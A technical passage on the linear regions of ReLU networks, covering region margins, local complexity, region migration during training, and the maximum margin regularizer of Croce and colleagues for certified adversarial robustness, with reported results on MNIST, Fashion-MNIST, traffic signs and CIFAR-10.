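Lee and colleagues measured the margins of an ordinarily trained network with four hidden layers and 98% accuracy on MNIST. Over 10,000 test images they found:

| Norm | 25th percentile of $d_B$ | Median | 75th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_1$ | 0.0022 | 0.0053 | 0.0106 | 0.0866 |
| $l_2$ | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0091 |

The $l_\infty$ margin is never larger than the $l_2$ margin, because an $l_\infty$ ball contains the $l_2$ ball of the same radius. The $l_\infty$ margin is therefore at most about 0.0006 for half of the images, more than 150 times smaller than the $l_\infty$ size of 0.1 that Croce and colleagues used to attack their MNIST network.

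The measured percentiles are almost exactly what would be expected if boundaries were scattered at random around each image, on average one per 0.00091 of $l_2$ distance, with no empty space close to the image. The distance to the nearest boundary would then have an exponential distribution, with quartiles of 0.00026, 0.00063 and 0.00126 and a largest value of about 0.0089 among 10,000 images. Ordinary training therefore seems to have left no buffer between the images and the boundaries. If the same density held farther out, a ball of radius 0.1 around an image would reach the hyperplanes of about 110 of the network's 1,200 neurons.

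Percentiles of $d_B$ depend on the scale of the inputs. A recurrent network that Lee and colleagues trained to identify speakers had a median $l_2$ margin of 0.00006, but its inputs are speech measurements, so this doesn't show that its regions are ten times smaller in any useful sense. The choice of norm matters less, because the $l_1$ and $l_2$ margins rank inputs similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. A more serious limitation is that $d_B$ depends only on the nearest boundary, not on how many others lie just behind it.

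Lee and colleagues also counted the distinct regions among the test images. Images with the same activation pattern share a region, so the number of patterns is an upper bound on the number of regions with different gradients. The number of distinct gradients is a lower bound. Both were 10,000, the number of test images, so no two images shared a region. The count can't exceed the number of images, so it would still be 10,000 if every margin were ten times smaller.

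### Stable neurons

Another useful measure is the share of stable neurons, which keep their state throughout the ball, because exact verification gets harder as more neurons can switch inside it. A first-layer neuron is stable at radius $\varepsilon$ if its switching distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. Checking stability in later layers requires bounds on each neuron's input. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to compute them. Interval arithmetic passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the layers, but it ignores dependencies between neurons, so its ranges are loose. Solving a linear program for each limit gives tighter ranges but takes more time.

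Either way, the result is a lower bound on the share of stable neurons, because a loose range can make a stable neuron look unstable. Sampling inputs from the ball gives an upper bound, because it can show that a neuron switches but can't prove that it doesn't.

A high share of stable neurons can still leave a hard problem. The convolutional network that Croce and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has 6,244 units, so if 95% of them are stable, about 312 can still switch. The share also gives equal weight to all neurons, however much they influence the scores.

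### Local complexity

Local complexity measures how many region boundaries pass near a point. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate it as follows:

1. Choose $P$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_P$ at right angles to one another, and take the $2P$ points $x \pm r v_p$.
2. Pass these points through the first layer, and count the neurons whose input is positive at some of the points and negative at others.
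3. Pass the outputs to the next layer, count again, and add up the counts over the layers.

In most experiments, Humayun and colleagues used $P = 25$ and $r = 0.005$. If the count is zero, the activation pattern is constant on the whole convex hull of the points, by the same layer-by-layer argument that proves the formula for $d_B$. If some neuron switches, the counts in later layers are approximate, because the ReLUs bend the neighbourhood. In a convolutional network, Humayun and colleagues found little distortion up to $r = 0.014$, but at larger radii the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth.

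The 25 directions cover only a small part of a 784-dimensional space. For random directions, the points typically reach only about $0.08r$ towards any particular hyperplane. With $r = 0.005$, the count therefore mostly includes boundaries within about 0.0004 of the image, although the points lie 0.005 away.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity as a density instead. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the constant term of each neuron, and take the expected area of region boundary per unit of volume around $x$. They then average over the data and show that

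$$\mathrm{LC} \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla z_i(x)\|_2 \; \varphi_\sigma(z_i(x))\big],$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. The sum includes a neuron at $x$ only if a chain of active neurons connects it to the output. This removes some of the boundaries that make $d_B$ unnecessarily small. Noise of size $\sigma$ moves a neuron's hyperplane by about $\sigma/\|\nabla z_i\|_2$, so a neuron contributes substantially only if its switching distance is not much larger than that.

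Neither version can replace $d_B$, because an input with a single boundary very close by has low local complexity but a tiny region margin. Averaging over the data also hides the inputs with the most boundaries around them.

### What batch normalization and other choices do

Batch normalization is a common layer that subtracts from each neuron's input its mean over the current training batch, then divides by the standard deviation. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, prove that the subtraction minimizes the average squared distance from the batch to each of the layer's boundaries. An input $u$ to the layer lies at distance $|\langle w, u\rangle - \mu| / \|w\|_2$ from the hyperplane $\langle w, u\rangle = \mu$, where $w$ is the neuron's weight vector. The average of the squared distance is smallest when $\mu$ is the batch mean of $\langle w, u\rangle$, which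 is what batch normalization subtracts. Every hyperplane then passes through the batch mean of the layer's inputs. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't move the hyperplane, although the learned shift that usually follows can. The theorem concerns distances in the space of the layer's inputs, so beyond the first layer it doesn't directly determine distances between images and region boundaries.

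Experiments by Humayun and colleagues support the same conclusion. Adding batch normalization to a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 raised its local complexity. In a residual network trained on the full ImageNet with batch normalization, local complexity kept growing throughout training.

The training objective also affects region size. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with self-supervised networks in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*. Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled images, for example by giving two altered copies of an image similar representations. They counted regions on a two-dimensional slice through three MNIST images of different classes. The classifier had 12,817 regions and 88% accuracy. The network trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had 4,297 regions with almost three times the average area,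 and 84% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier had 78,178 regions and 80% accuracy, while the SimCLR network had 8,080 regions and 76% accuracy.

A two-dimensional slice makes regions look larger than they are. In a 784-dimensional space, the distance from an input to a hyperplane is typically about 20 times larger when measured within a random plane through the input. Slices are therefore better for comparing networks than for estimating $d_B$.

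Fewer regions can be a bad sign. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that a ReLU network can have at most $\prod_l (n_l + 1)$ linear pieces along a straight line, where $n_l$ is the width of layer $l$. For four layers of 300 neurons this is about 8 billion, and trained networks typically have far fewer. Qi and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on low-dimensional inputs with random labels and counted every region in a bounded domain. Networks given more points to fit had markedly fewer regions, and in the hardest cases they often failed to form a useful decision boundary.

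### Boundaries that move away late in training

Humayun and colleagues followed local complexity during training and found that it usually falls at first, rises until the network fits its training data, and then falls again. They call the last phase region migration because the boundaries move away from the data and gather near the decision boundary. The network becomes more robust to attacks during this phase, often long after its test accuracy has levelled off.

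One example is a fully connected network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. Its final fall in local complexity and its rise in robustness both began after about 10,000 steps. An 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, without batch normalization, also began to gain robustness after about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps, its accuracy under attack almost equaled its ordinary test accuracy. Local complexity also fell around random points, so the region boundaries hadn't just moved to the empty space between images. Exact plots of two-dimensional slices showed them concentrated around the decision boundary.

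Robustness emerged earlier with larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more training data, and later with random labels. The effect of weight decay on the timing depended on its strength. The late gain in robustness didn't appear with batch normalization. This considerably limits the result, because many standard image classifiers use batch normalization.

These results are evidence of a close association, but they don't show that larger regions cause robustness. Local complexity fell before robustness rose, and interventions that delayed one also delayed the other. However, batch normalization, width and batch size affect much more than regions, and both changes could come from the network becoming flatter around its training data. Humayun and colleagues say they don't understand why the boundaries first gather around the data and then move away.

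Humayun and colleagues measured the gain in robustness against attacks and did not certify it. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss, with 10 steps on most datasets and 100 on MNIST. Region migration leaves the function flat near the data and steep near the decision boundary, so part of the gain could come from masked gradients, as in Goodfellow's staircase example. The attacks had $l_\infty$ sizes of 0.03 to 0.2, but local complexity was measured with $r = 0.005$ or less, so a fall in local complexity doesn't show that an attack of size 0.03 stays inside one region.

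### The theory behind the link

Patel and Montúfar connect local complexity to the average gradient norm of the network over the data, which they call total variation. Leaving out two correction terms that they expect to be small, their bound is

$$\text{average gradient norm} \;\le\; \frac{\max_l C_l}{L\,c}\;\mathrm{LC}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $c$ is a constant that depends on the noise, and $C_l$ is the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after layer $l$. If the $C_l$ are fixed, low local complexity forces the average gradient to be small. But during training, region migration makes the function steeper near the decision boundary, which can raise the $C_l$ and weaken the bound. Patel and Montúfar found that the relationship between the $C_l$ and the gradient can complicate the training dynamics, and caution that the theorem may not fully explain those dynamics.

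The step from a small average gradient to robustness is weaker still. They prove it for a network with a single input. If the score at $\bar x$ exceeds $\gamma$, and the data density is at least $c_\varepsilon$ everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $\bar x$, then an average gradient norm of at most $c_\varepsilon\gamma$ rules out adversarial examples in that interval. The score would have to fall by more than $\gamma$ between $\bar x$ and an adversarial example, and because the density bound holds at every point in between, that fall would push the average gradient norm above $c_\varepsilon\gamma$. In 784 dimensions, the score can fall steeply along a narrow path that contains almost none of the data, with hardly any effect on the average gradient.

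In their own experiment, they trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images. Both quantities fell late in training, while robustness to attacks rose. This replicates the pattern that Humayun and colleagues found with nearly the same set-up.

### Massive activations as a possible cause

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, attribute region migration to massive activations, a few entries in a hidden layer that are orders of magnitude larger than the others. Suppose that entry $k$ of a layer's input $u$ is massive. A neuron's input $\langle w, u\rangle + b$ is then mostly $w_k u_k$, and modest changes in the other entries can't alter its sign. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that, if the other entries have a total norm below $\eta|u_k|$, the layer's input is farther than $\delta$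 from every neuron's hyperplane whenever

$$|u_k| > \max_i \frac{\delta\|w_i\|_2 + |b_i|}{|w_{i,k}| - \eta\|w_{i,-k}\|_2},$$

where $w_{i,-k}$ is the weight vector of neuron $i$ without entry $k$. For $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = 1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, the first entry must exceed 10.

The denominator must be positive for every neuron in the layer. With random weights and 200 neurons, this would typically require the massive entry to be around 2,000 times larger than the norm of the other entries. Trained weights may satisfy the condition more easily. The extension to whole networks assumes fully connected layers with residual connections and leaves out attention and normalization layers.

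Fahradyan and colleagues tested the idea on several architectures, including residual networks and transformers, and found that massive activations, falling local complexity and robustness appeared together. They used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients and so is less likely to fail just because the function is flat. They applied AutoAttack only to images, with perturbations of 0.03 on MNIST, the smallest size Humayun and colleagues used, and 0.0025 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0025 is less than one grey level of an 8-bit image.

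To test for causation, they set the largest activations to zero, and compared the effect with setting the same number of random activations to zero. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged, whether or not the predictions are correct:

| Network | Change | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
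| | largest 4 set to zero | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | random 4 set to zero | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT on Shakespeare text | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | largest 4 set to zero | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | random 4 set to zero | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M, a language model | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | largest 6 set to zero | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | random 6 set to zero | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

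The results support the claim that massive activations keep neurons away from their switching points. They are weaker evidence that this distance makes the networks robust. Zeroing the largest activations also cut accuracy sharply, and a damaged network may change its predictions more easily for reasons unrelated to its regions. Zeroing random activations doesn't control for this, because it does almost no damage. A stronger test would raise local complexity without lowering accuracy.

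Since transformers with softmax attention have no linear regions, local complexity in these three networks only counts the neurons whose input changes sign near a data point. Fahradyan and colleagues say it is unclear why massive activations arise.

### When a small region margin doesn't matter

A boundary close to an input is harmless if the function barely changes across it. According to Plate and colleagues, Gamba and colleagues (2022) found that many linear regions in trained networks are locally redundant because they have similar affine functions. A network can therefore have very small region margins and still be nearly linear over a much larger ball.

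The overshoot bound for one hidden layer can certify a much larger radius than the single-region theorem. Suppose the lead is 2, its gradient has norm 1, and one neuron switches at a distance of 0.0006, changing the gradient by a vector of norm 0.01. The bound on the lead at distance $\varepsilon$ is then $2 - \varepsilon - 0.01(\varepsilon - 0.0006)$, which stays positive up to $\varepsilon = 1.98$, while the single-region theorem certifies only 0.0006.

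The changes add up when many such neurons switch. If neurons switch at the density estimated above for the MNIST network, one per 0.00091 of distance, and each changes the gradient by a vector of norm 0.01, the bound becomes about $2 - \varepsilon - 5.5\varepsilon^2$. It remains positive up to $\varepsilon = 0.52$, more than 800 times the median region margin. In real networks, some neurons have much more influence than others, and in deeper networks the errors also pass from layer to layer, so the true gain has to be measured for each network.

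A low percentile of $d_B$ therefore does not by itself justify a region penalty. The next check is to run a verifier that lets neurons switch, such as a convex relaxation, on the same test inputs at the target radius. If the verifier certifies most of them, a penalty would add little. If it fails on many of them, but attacks rarely succeed and many neurons are unstable at that radius, the network may well be robust but too hard to verify. A penalty that moves the boundaries away from the inputs is then worth trying.

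## Training with the maximum margin regularizer

The single-region theorem certifies the smaller of two distances, the region margin $d_B$ and the local decision margin $d_D$. A training penalty that aims at this certificate therefore has to raise both. The maximum margin regularizer (MMR) of Croce and colleagues has one term for each:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(x) = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

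The targets $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are distances in the input space, in the same norm as the guarantee. Each term is a hinge, which falls in a straight line as the distance grows and stays at zero once the distance reaches the target. The bar on $\bar d_D$ marks a signed version of the local decision margin, which compares the true class $y$ with its rivals instead of the predicted class:

$$\bar d_D(x) = \min_{s \ne y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_s(x)}{\|V_y - V_s\|_q}.$$

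It equals $d_D$ if the network classifies $x$ correctly and is negative if it doesn't.

Because of the hinge, an input that is already far enough from both kinds of boundary stops influencing the weights. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) uses a hinge of the same shape in its own penalty. It compares this penalty with the training method of Wong and Kolter, which minimizes a worst-case loss computed from a convex relaxation and keeps rewarding larger margins on inputs that are already robust. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' networks had far fewer inputs with unnecessarily large certified radii, which they think is why the networks lost less accuracy.

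### What each term changes

In the example network, let both inputs from the earlier table belong to class 1, use the $l_2$ norm and set both targets to 1.5:

| Input | $d_B$ | $\bar d_D$ | Region term | Decision term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $(1.5,-2)$ | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 2/3 |

At $(0,0)$, the penalty comes from the first ReLU, which receives $z_1 = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and switches at a distance of 1. For a ReLU that is off, with weights $w$, constant $b$ and switching distance $d = -(\langle w, x\rangle + b)/\|w\|_2$, the derivatives are

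$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial b} = -\frac{1}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial d}{\partial w} = -\frac{x}{\|w\|_2} - d\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2^2}.$$

Here they are $-0.2$ for the constant and $(-0.12, -0.16)$ for the weights, so training makes the constant more negative and shrinks the weights. If only the constant changes, it must fall from $-5$ to $-7.5$ for the penalty to reach zero. The certified radius then rises from 1 to 1.5. The robust radius rises too, from 1.237 to 1.68, because the steep region beyond the boundary has moved away from the input.

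At $(1.5,-2)$, the network's lead is 0.5 and its gradient has norm 1. Training can raise the lead, for example by lowering the constant in the score of class 2 from 2 to 1. It can also shrink the gradient, for example by changing the second ReLU's weight on $x_1$ from $-1$ to $-2/3$, which gives a lead of 1 and a gradient norm of 2/3. Either change brings $\bar d_D$ to 1.5. The region margin stays at 1.7, so the robust radius becomes exactly 1.5.

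Multiplying a neuron's weights and constant by the same positive number doesn't move its hyperplane, so it doesn't change $d_B$. Multiplying all the class scores by a positive number doesn't change $\bar d_D$ either. Training can therefore lower the cross-entropy of a correctly classified image by scaling up the scores, but MMR falls only if the boundaries move relative to the images.

Dividing by the gradient norm also makes a single target meaningful for all images. Liu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with a hinge in Wong and Kolter's method, which has no such division, and saw no improvement. They explain that the size of the score differences varies from image to image, so it is difficult or impossible to find one threshold that suits all of them.

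With the $l_\infty$ norm, the denominators are sums of absolute weights. Shrinking a nonzero weight by a given amount reduces the denominator by the same amount, however small the weight is, so the penalty tends to push many weights to zero. Croce and colleagues found very sparse filters in their $l_\infty$ convolutional networks. On MNIST, only the MMR networks kept this sparsity in the second convolutional layer. The researchers think the sparsity helps verifiers.

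### Why the decision term has a sign

Suppose the true class of the input $(1.5,-2)$ were class 2, so that the network misclassified it. Its unsigned margin is 0.5, and a penalty on that margin would lead training to increase it, putting the input deeper in the wrong class. If $(0,0)$ were also misclassified, its unsigned margin of 2 would incur no penalty. With the sign, the margins are $-0.5$ and $-2$, the decision terms are 1.33 and 2.33, and training lowers them by moving the decision boundary to the other side of each input. The region term needs no sign because neither side of a region boundary is the correct one.

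A side effect of the signed term is that training can reduce it on a misclassified input by making the function steeper there. If the true class trails by 1 and the gradient has norm 1, then $\bar d_D = -1$ and the term is 1.67. If the gradient has norm 0.1, then $\bar d_D = -10$ and the term is 7.67. The term grows without limit as the gradient norm shrinks. Once the input is correctly classified, the term favours a flatter function instead. Misclassified inputs are most common at the start of training, which is a reason to give the penalty little weight at first.

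According to Croce and colleagues, Elsayed and colleagues proposed in 2018 an expression similar to the decision term alone, as a loss for general neural networks, without deriving it from a robustness guarantee.

### Averaging over the nearest hyperplanes

In practice, Croce and colleagues train with a version that averages over several hyperplanes. Let $d_B^i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the $i$-th nearest hyperplane of its region, and $\bar d_D^i(x)$ the $i$-th smallest of the signed distances to the decision hyperplanes. The penalty becomes

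$$\mathrm{kMMR}(x) = \frac{1}{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B} \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_B^i(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \frac{1}{k_D}\sum_{i=1}^{k_D} \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar d_D^i(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big),$$

and training minimizes the average of $\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{kMMR}(x)$ over the training set, where CE is the cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $k_B = k_D = 1$, this is the original MMR.

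The guarantee depends only on the nearest hyperplane, but penalizing that hyperplane alone enlarges the regions slowly. In the ordinarily trained MNIST network from the previous section, about 110 hyperplanes would lie within an $l_2$ distance of 0.1 from a typical image. With $k_B = 1$, each training step pushes away only the nearest of these, and a second one is pushed only once it has become the nearest. Each first-layer hyperplane is also the same for every image, so moving it away from one image may move it closer to another. Croce and Hein say that pushing many hyperplanes at once enlarges the regions faster and more effectively because there are so many around each input.

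Averaging also helps verifiers that look beyond the first region, because they work better when many hyperplanes are far away, not only the nearest.

However, averaging weakens the penalty on the hyperplane that determines $d_B$. In the example at $(0,0)$, the two switching distances are 1 and 4. With $k_B = 2$, the region term is $(1/3 + 0)/2 = 1/6$, half its value with $k_B = 1$. If the average covers 100 hyperplanes and 99 of them are beyond the target, the penalty is only 0.01 even when the last one passes through the input. For this reason, $k_B$ should shrink during training.

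Croce and colleagues plot a network's regions on a two-dimensional slice through three MNIST images. The network has one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs, and the regions are much larger with the penalty than without it.

### The published recipe

Croce and colleagues searched a grid of values for $\lambda$, $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ on every dataset and architecture, and kept the rest of the recipe nearly constant:

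| Setting | Published choice |
|---|---|
| Targets | $\gamma_B = \gamma_D$, usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius $\varepsilon$ to certify |
| Region hyperplanes $k_B$ | falls linearly from 10% to 2% of the hidden units |
| Decision hyperplanes $k_D$ | the number of classes, so every rival counts |
| Penalty weight | rises linearly from $\lambda/10$ to $\lambda$ over the first 10 epochs |
| Length | 100 epochs (passes over the training set) in batches of 128 |
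| Learning rate (Adam optimizer) | 0.001, or 0.0001 and less for $l_2$ on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST; 10 times lower in the last 10 epochs |
| Adversarial training | optional; half of each batch consists of attacked images |

The code page of Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) lists two complete settings for an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1, both with adversarial training. For a convolutional network on MNIST, $\lambda = 0.5$ and both targets are 0.2. For a network with one hidden layer on Fashion-MNIST, $\lambda = 1$ and both targets are 0.15. These are good starting points for a new search.

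**Targets.** The targets should be larger than $\varepsilon$ because training balances the penalty against the cross-entropy, so many images settle short of the target, and because test images can lie closer to the boundaries than training images do. With a target of $2\varepsilon$, a hyperplane at distance $\varepsilon$ still contributes 0.5 to the sum before averaging, so training keeps pushing it away. Liu and colleagues similarly use 1.5 times the radius in their penalty. If the targets are too small, the penalty on the training set falls almost to zero while many test images remain uncertified at $\varepsilon$. If they are too large, most terms stay active throughout training and the test error rises, because the penalty keeps competing with the cross-entropy on images that are already safe.

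Setting $\gamma_D$ below $\gamma_B$ puts more emphasis on enlarging the linear regions. Croce and colleagues point out that this gives an exact radius for more inputs, since a radius is exact when $d_D \le d_B$. In their grid search, however, equal targets gave the best robustness.

**The number of hyperplanes.** In a network with 1,024 hidden units, $k_B$ falls from about 102 to about 20 during training. The large initial value moves many boundaries at once, and the small final value concentrates the penalty on those that matter for the certificate. Croce and colleagues report that this schedule also makes training more stable. To check whether $k_B$ is too small or too large, one can track the percentiles of $d_B$ and the share of stable neurons on a sample of images. With $k_B = 1$, both would rise very slowly even as $\lambda$ grows. If $k_B$ stays too large, the share of stable neurons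 increases but the lower percentiles of $d_B$ remain close to zero.

Croce and colleagues raise the weight of the penalty gradually because this also makes training more stable. One plausible source of instability is the decision term, which is unbounded for misclassified inputs. Another may be the region term, which pushes each hyperplane away from an image on whichever side it already lies. These sides initially depend on the random starting weights, so a strong penalty would tend to preserve them whether or not they suit the task. Liu and colleagues leave out their penalty in the early stages, arguing that the boundaries of a poorly trained network are meaningless. For convolutional networks, they run ordinary adversarial training first.

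Even with the ramp, Croce and colleagues had optimization issues with the adversarially trained $l_2$ convolutional network on MNIST, and had to use the weights from epoch 50 instead of epoch 100. Its test error was 2.12%, compared with 0.85% for the same architecture with ordinary training. They also used lower learning rates for $l_2$ training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which suggests that training was generally delicate in these settings. It makes sense to save the weights regularly and to lower the learning rate if the loss jumps.

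For a convolutional MNIST network trained without the penalty, a mixed-integer solver limited to 120 seconds per image certified about 1% of 1,000 test images. With the penalty, the solver settled at least 99.3% of them at every penalty weight $\lambda$ that Croce and colleagues tried. Robustness improved as $\lambda$ rose to 2, but at $\lambda = 3$ the network became less robust and the solver took longer.

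Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own penalty on CIFAR-10. With a small weight, the network resembled an adversarially trained one, with a low test error but hardly any certificates. As the weight grew, the test error rose steadily, while the certified robust error first fell and then rose again. They attribute the final rise to training becoming numerically harder. If both errors rise as the weight grows, the weight is too large, and lowering it improves both.

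**Adversarial training.** The decision term uses the affine function at the input, which can differ from the network beyond the region boundary. An attack evaluates the network itself there, so training on attacked images adds information that the penalty lacks. Croce and colleagues use projected gradient descent with 40 steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 7 on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The step size is $2\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps.

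For an MNIST network with one hidden layer, adding attacked images to training lowered the proven upper bound on the $l_\infty$ robust error from 24.9% to 14.1% and barely changed the test error. The benefit for $l_2$ was less consistent. The average certified radius of a one-hidden-layer network rose from 0.50 to 0.66 on Fashion-MNIST, but that of a ten-layer network on MNIST fell from 0.48 to 0.40. For an $l_2$ convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the bound on the robust error worsened from 35.3% to 39.1%. Adversarial training is worth trying, but the certified results with and without it should be compared, because attack results alone would not reveal such a loss.

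The attacks add little computation, because most of it goes into computing the neurons' affine functions. For a fully connected network with $N$ layers of $n$ neurons and $m$ inputs, Liu and colleagues give the complexity of an MMR step as order $Nn^2m$. Training on a convex relaxation has order $N^2n^3$, which is larger by a factor of $Nn/m$, the ratio of hidden neurons to inputs. MMR therefore takes relatively little computation for networks with many neurons and few inputs, though its memory requirements can still be prohibitive for large images.

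### What happens without the region term

The decision term already pushes the decision boundary away, so Croce and colleagues tested whether the region term is necessary by training networks with the decision term alone. They then compared two $l_2$ bounds, averaged over 1,000 test images. The lower bound is the radius certified by a convex relaxation, and the upper bound is the size of the smallest perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack.

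| Dataset and hidden layers | Test error, both terms | Lower bound | Upper bound | Test error, decision term only | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 1.51% | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.93% | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 1.87% | 0.48 | 1.48 | 1.21% | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 11.15% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 12.09% | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 12.82% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 12.41% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
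| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 10.22% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 9.83% | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 11.73% | 0.68 | 1.18 | 10.32% | 0.13 | 1.15 |

Dropping the region term reduced the certified radius in every case. The radius fell by about half on MNIST with one hidden layer and by 81% on traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST with ten hidden layers. It shrank more in the deeper networks, probably because a relaxation's errors build up from layer to layer when many neurons can switch on or off.

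The upper bounds show no such pattern. They are equal in one row, higher with both terms in three, and higher with the decision term alone in two. On MNIST with one hidden layer, the true average radius lies between 0.69 and 1.69 with the region term and between 0.35 and 1.69 without it, so either network could be more robust. The region term makes robustness easier to prove there. On Fashion-MNIST with one hidden layer, the network without the region term may well be more robust, since the attack needed an average perturbation of 1.30 to fool it, compared with 0.85 for the network with the term.

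The traffic sign results support the stronger conclusion that the region term made the network itself more robust in two cases. With one hidden layer, the certified average with both terms is 0.69, higher than the attack-based upper bound of 0.63 for the network trained without the region term. With ten hidden layers, the figures are 0.64 and 0.48.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Croce and colleagues chose networks with similar test errors, but the networks without the region term had lower test errors in five of the six rows, and on MNIST the gap is more than half a percentage point. A larger penalty weight might have improved their certificates while reducing their accuracy, but this seems unlikely to make up for the fivefold differences in the ten-layer networks. Croce and colleagues did not test the region term alone. Such a penalty would not act directly on the decision boundary,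 so an image could sit in the middle of a large region and still be close to a different class.

### How often the radius is exact

If the penalty works as intended, $d_D$ should be smaller than $d_B$ for many inputs, and the theorem then gives the exact robust radius. Croce and colleagues counted these cases in the $l_2$ norm over the whole test set, for networks whose accuracy was close to that of ordinary training:

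| Dataset and training | 1 hidden layer | 10 hidden layers | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, MMR | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 1.12% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Traffic signs, MMR | 99.97% | 94.86% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.37% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MMR | 11.22% | 9.90% | 0.09% |

(The count mentioned earlier for the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, 12,596 out of 12,630 images, comes to 99.73%.)

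The share of images with exact robustness values can be high because the linear regions are large or because the decision boundary is close, so the differences between datasets don't show that the traffic-sign networks are the most robust. With one hidden layer, the attack needed an average perturbation of 1.69 on MNIST but only 0.69 on traffic signs. The region term also has no effect once $d_B$ reaches its target, so an image whose decision boundary is much farther away usually gets only a lower bound. This happens to nearly all MNIST images.

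Where the exact radius was known, it was on average 0.6% larger than the relaxation's lower bound on the one-hidden-layer traffic-sign network, 6.5% larger on Fashion-MNIST and 14% larger on MNIST. The MNIST figure comes from only about 20 images.

### Why convolutional networks get almost no exact radii

Croce and colleagues do not explain the zeros in the last column, but the architecture suggests several causes.

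The first is the number of units. On MNIST, the convolutional network has $16 \cdot 14 \cdot 14 + 32 \cdot 7 \cdot 7 + 100 = 4{,}804$ ReLUs, against 1,024 in the fully connected networks, and one badly placed unit is enough to make the region margin small. The averaging makes this worse. At the end of training, 2% of the units is 96 hyperplanes, so the nearest one gets about a hundredth of the weight in the region term, compared with about a twentieth in the fully connected networks.

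Weight sharing is probably more important. In a fully connected first layer, each hyperplane has its own 784 weights and a constant, so training can adjust it without affecting the others in the layer. In the convolutional network, each first-layer filter has 16 weights and a constant, and 196 units apply it at different positions. The whole layer has 272 parameters for 3,136 hyperplanes. Moving one unit's boundary away from an image also changes the filter's other 195 boundaries. To give an image a large region margin, the filter's output would have to be far from zero at every position in the image. That is difficult for a filter that detects edges, because its output has to switch from off to on near each edge and will be close to zero at some positions.

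The third cause is the accuracy requirement. Croce and colleagues found it harder to preserve the test error of convolutional networks under the penalty, and the networks in the table had to stay close to the test error of ordinary training. The traffic-sign network had a test error of 7.4%, against 6.7% without the penalty. In a separate comparison, they accepted a network with a test error of 14.2%, and the proven bounds on its $l_2$ robust error at a radius of 0.2 were 0.7 percentage points apart. A stronger penalty can make a convolutional network easy to verify, but it roughly doubles the test error. They do not report how many exact radii that network had.

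Liu and colleagues evaluated the published MMR networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but left out the single-region bound because it gave only trivial results in practice. They write that linear regions are very small even in robust networks. This fits the convolutional networks, but the fully connected traffic-sign networks, which they did not test, are a clear exception.

The penalty still helps convolutional networks under verifiers that let neurons switch, because it moves many boundaries away even when it can't move them all. With a convex relaxation, the average certified $l_2$ radius rose from 0.04 to 0.38 on MNIST and from 0.03 to 0.17 on Fashion-MNIST. On traffic signs it rose only from 0.06 to 0.09, while the attack-based upper bound was 0.59.

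## Other penalties that enlarge regions or keep neurons stable

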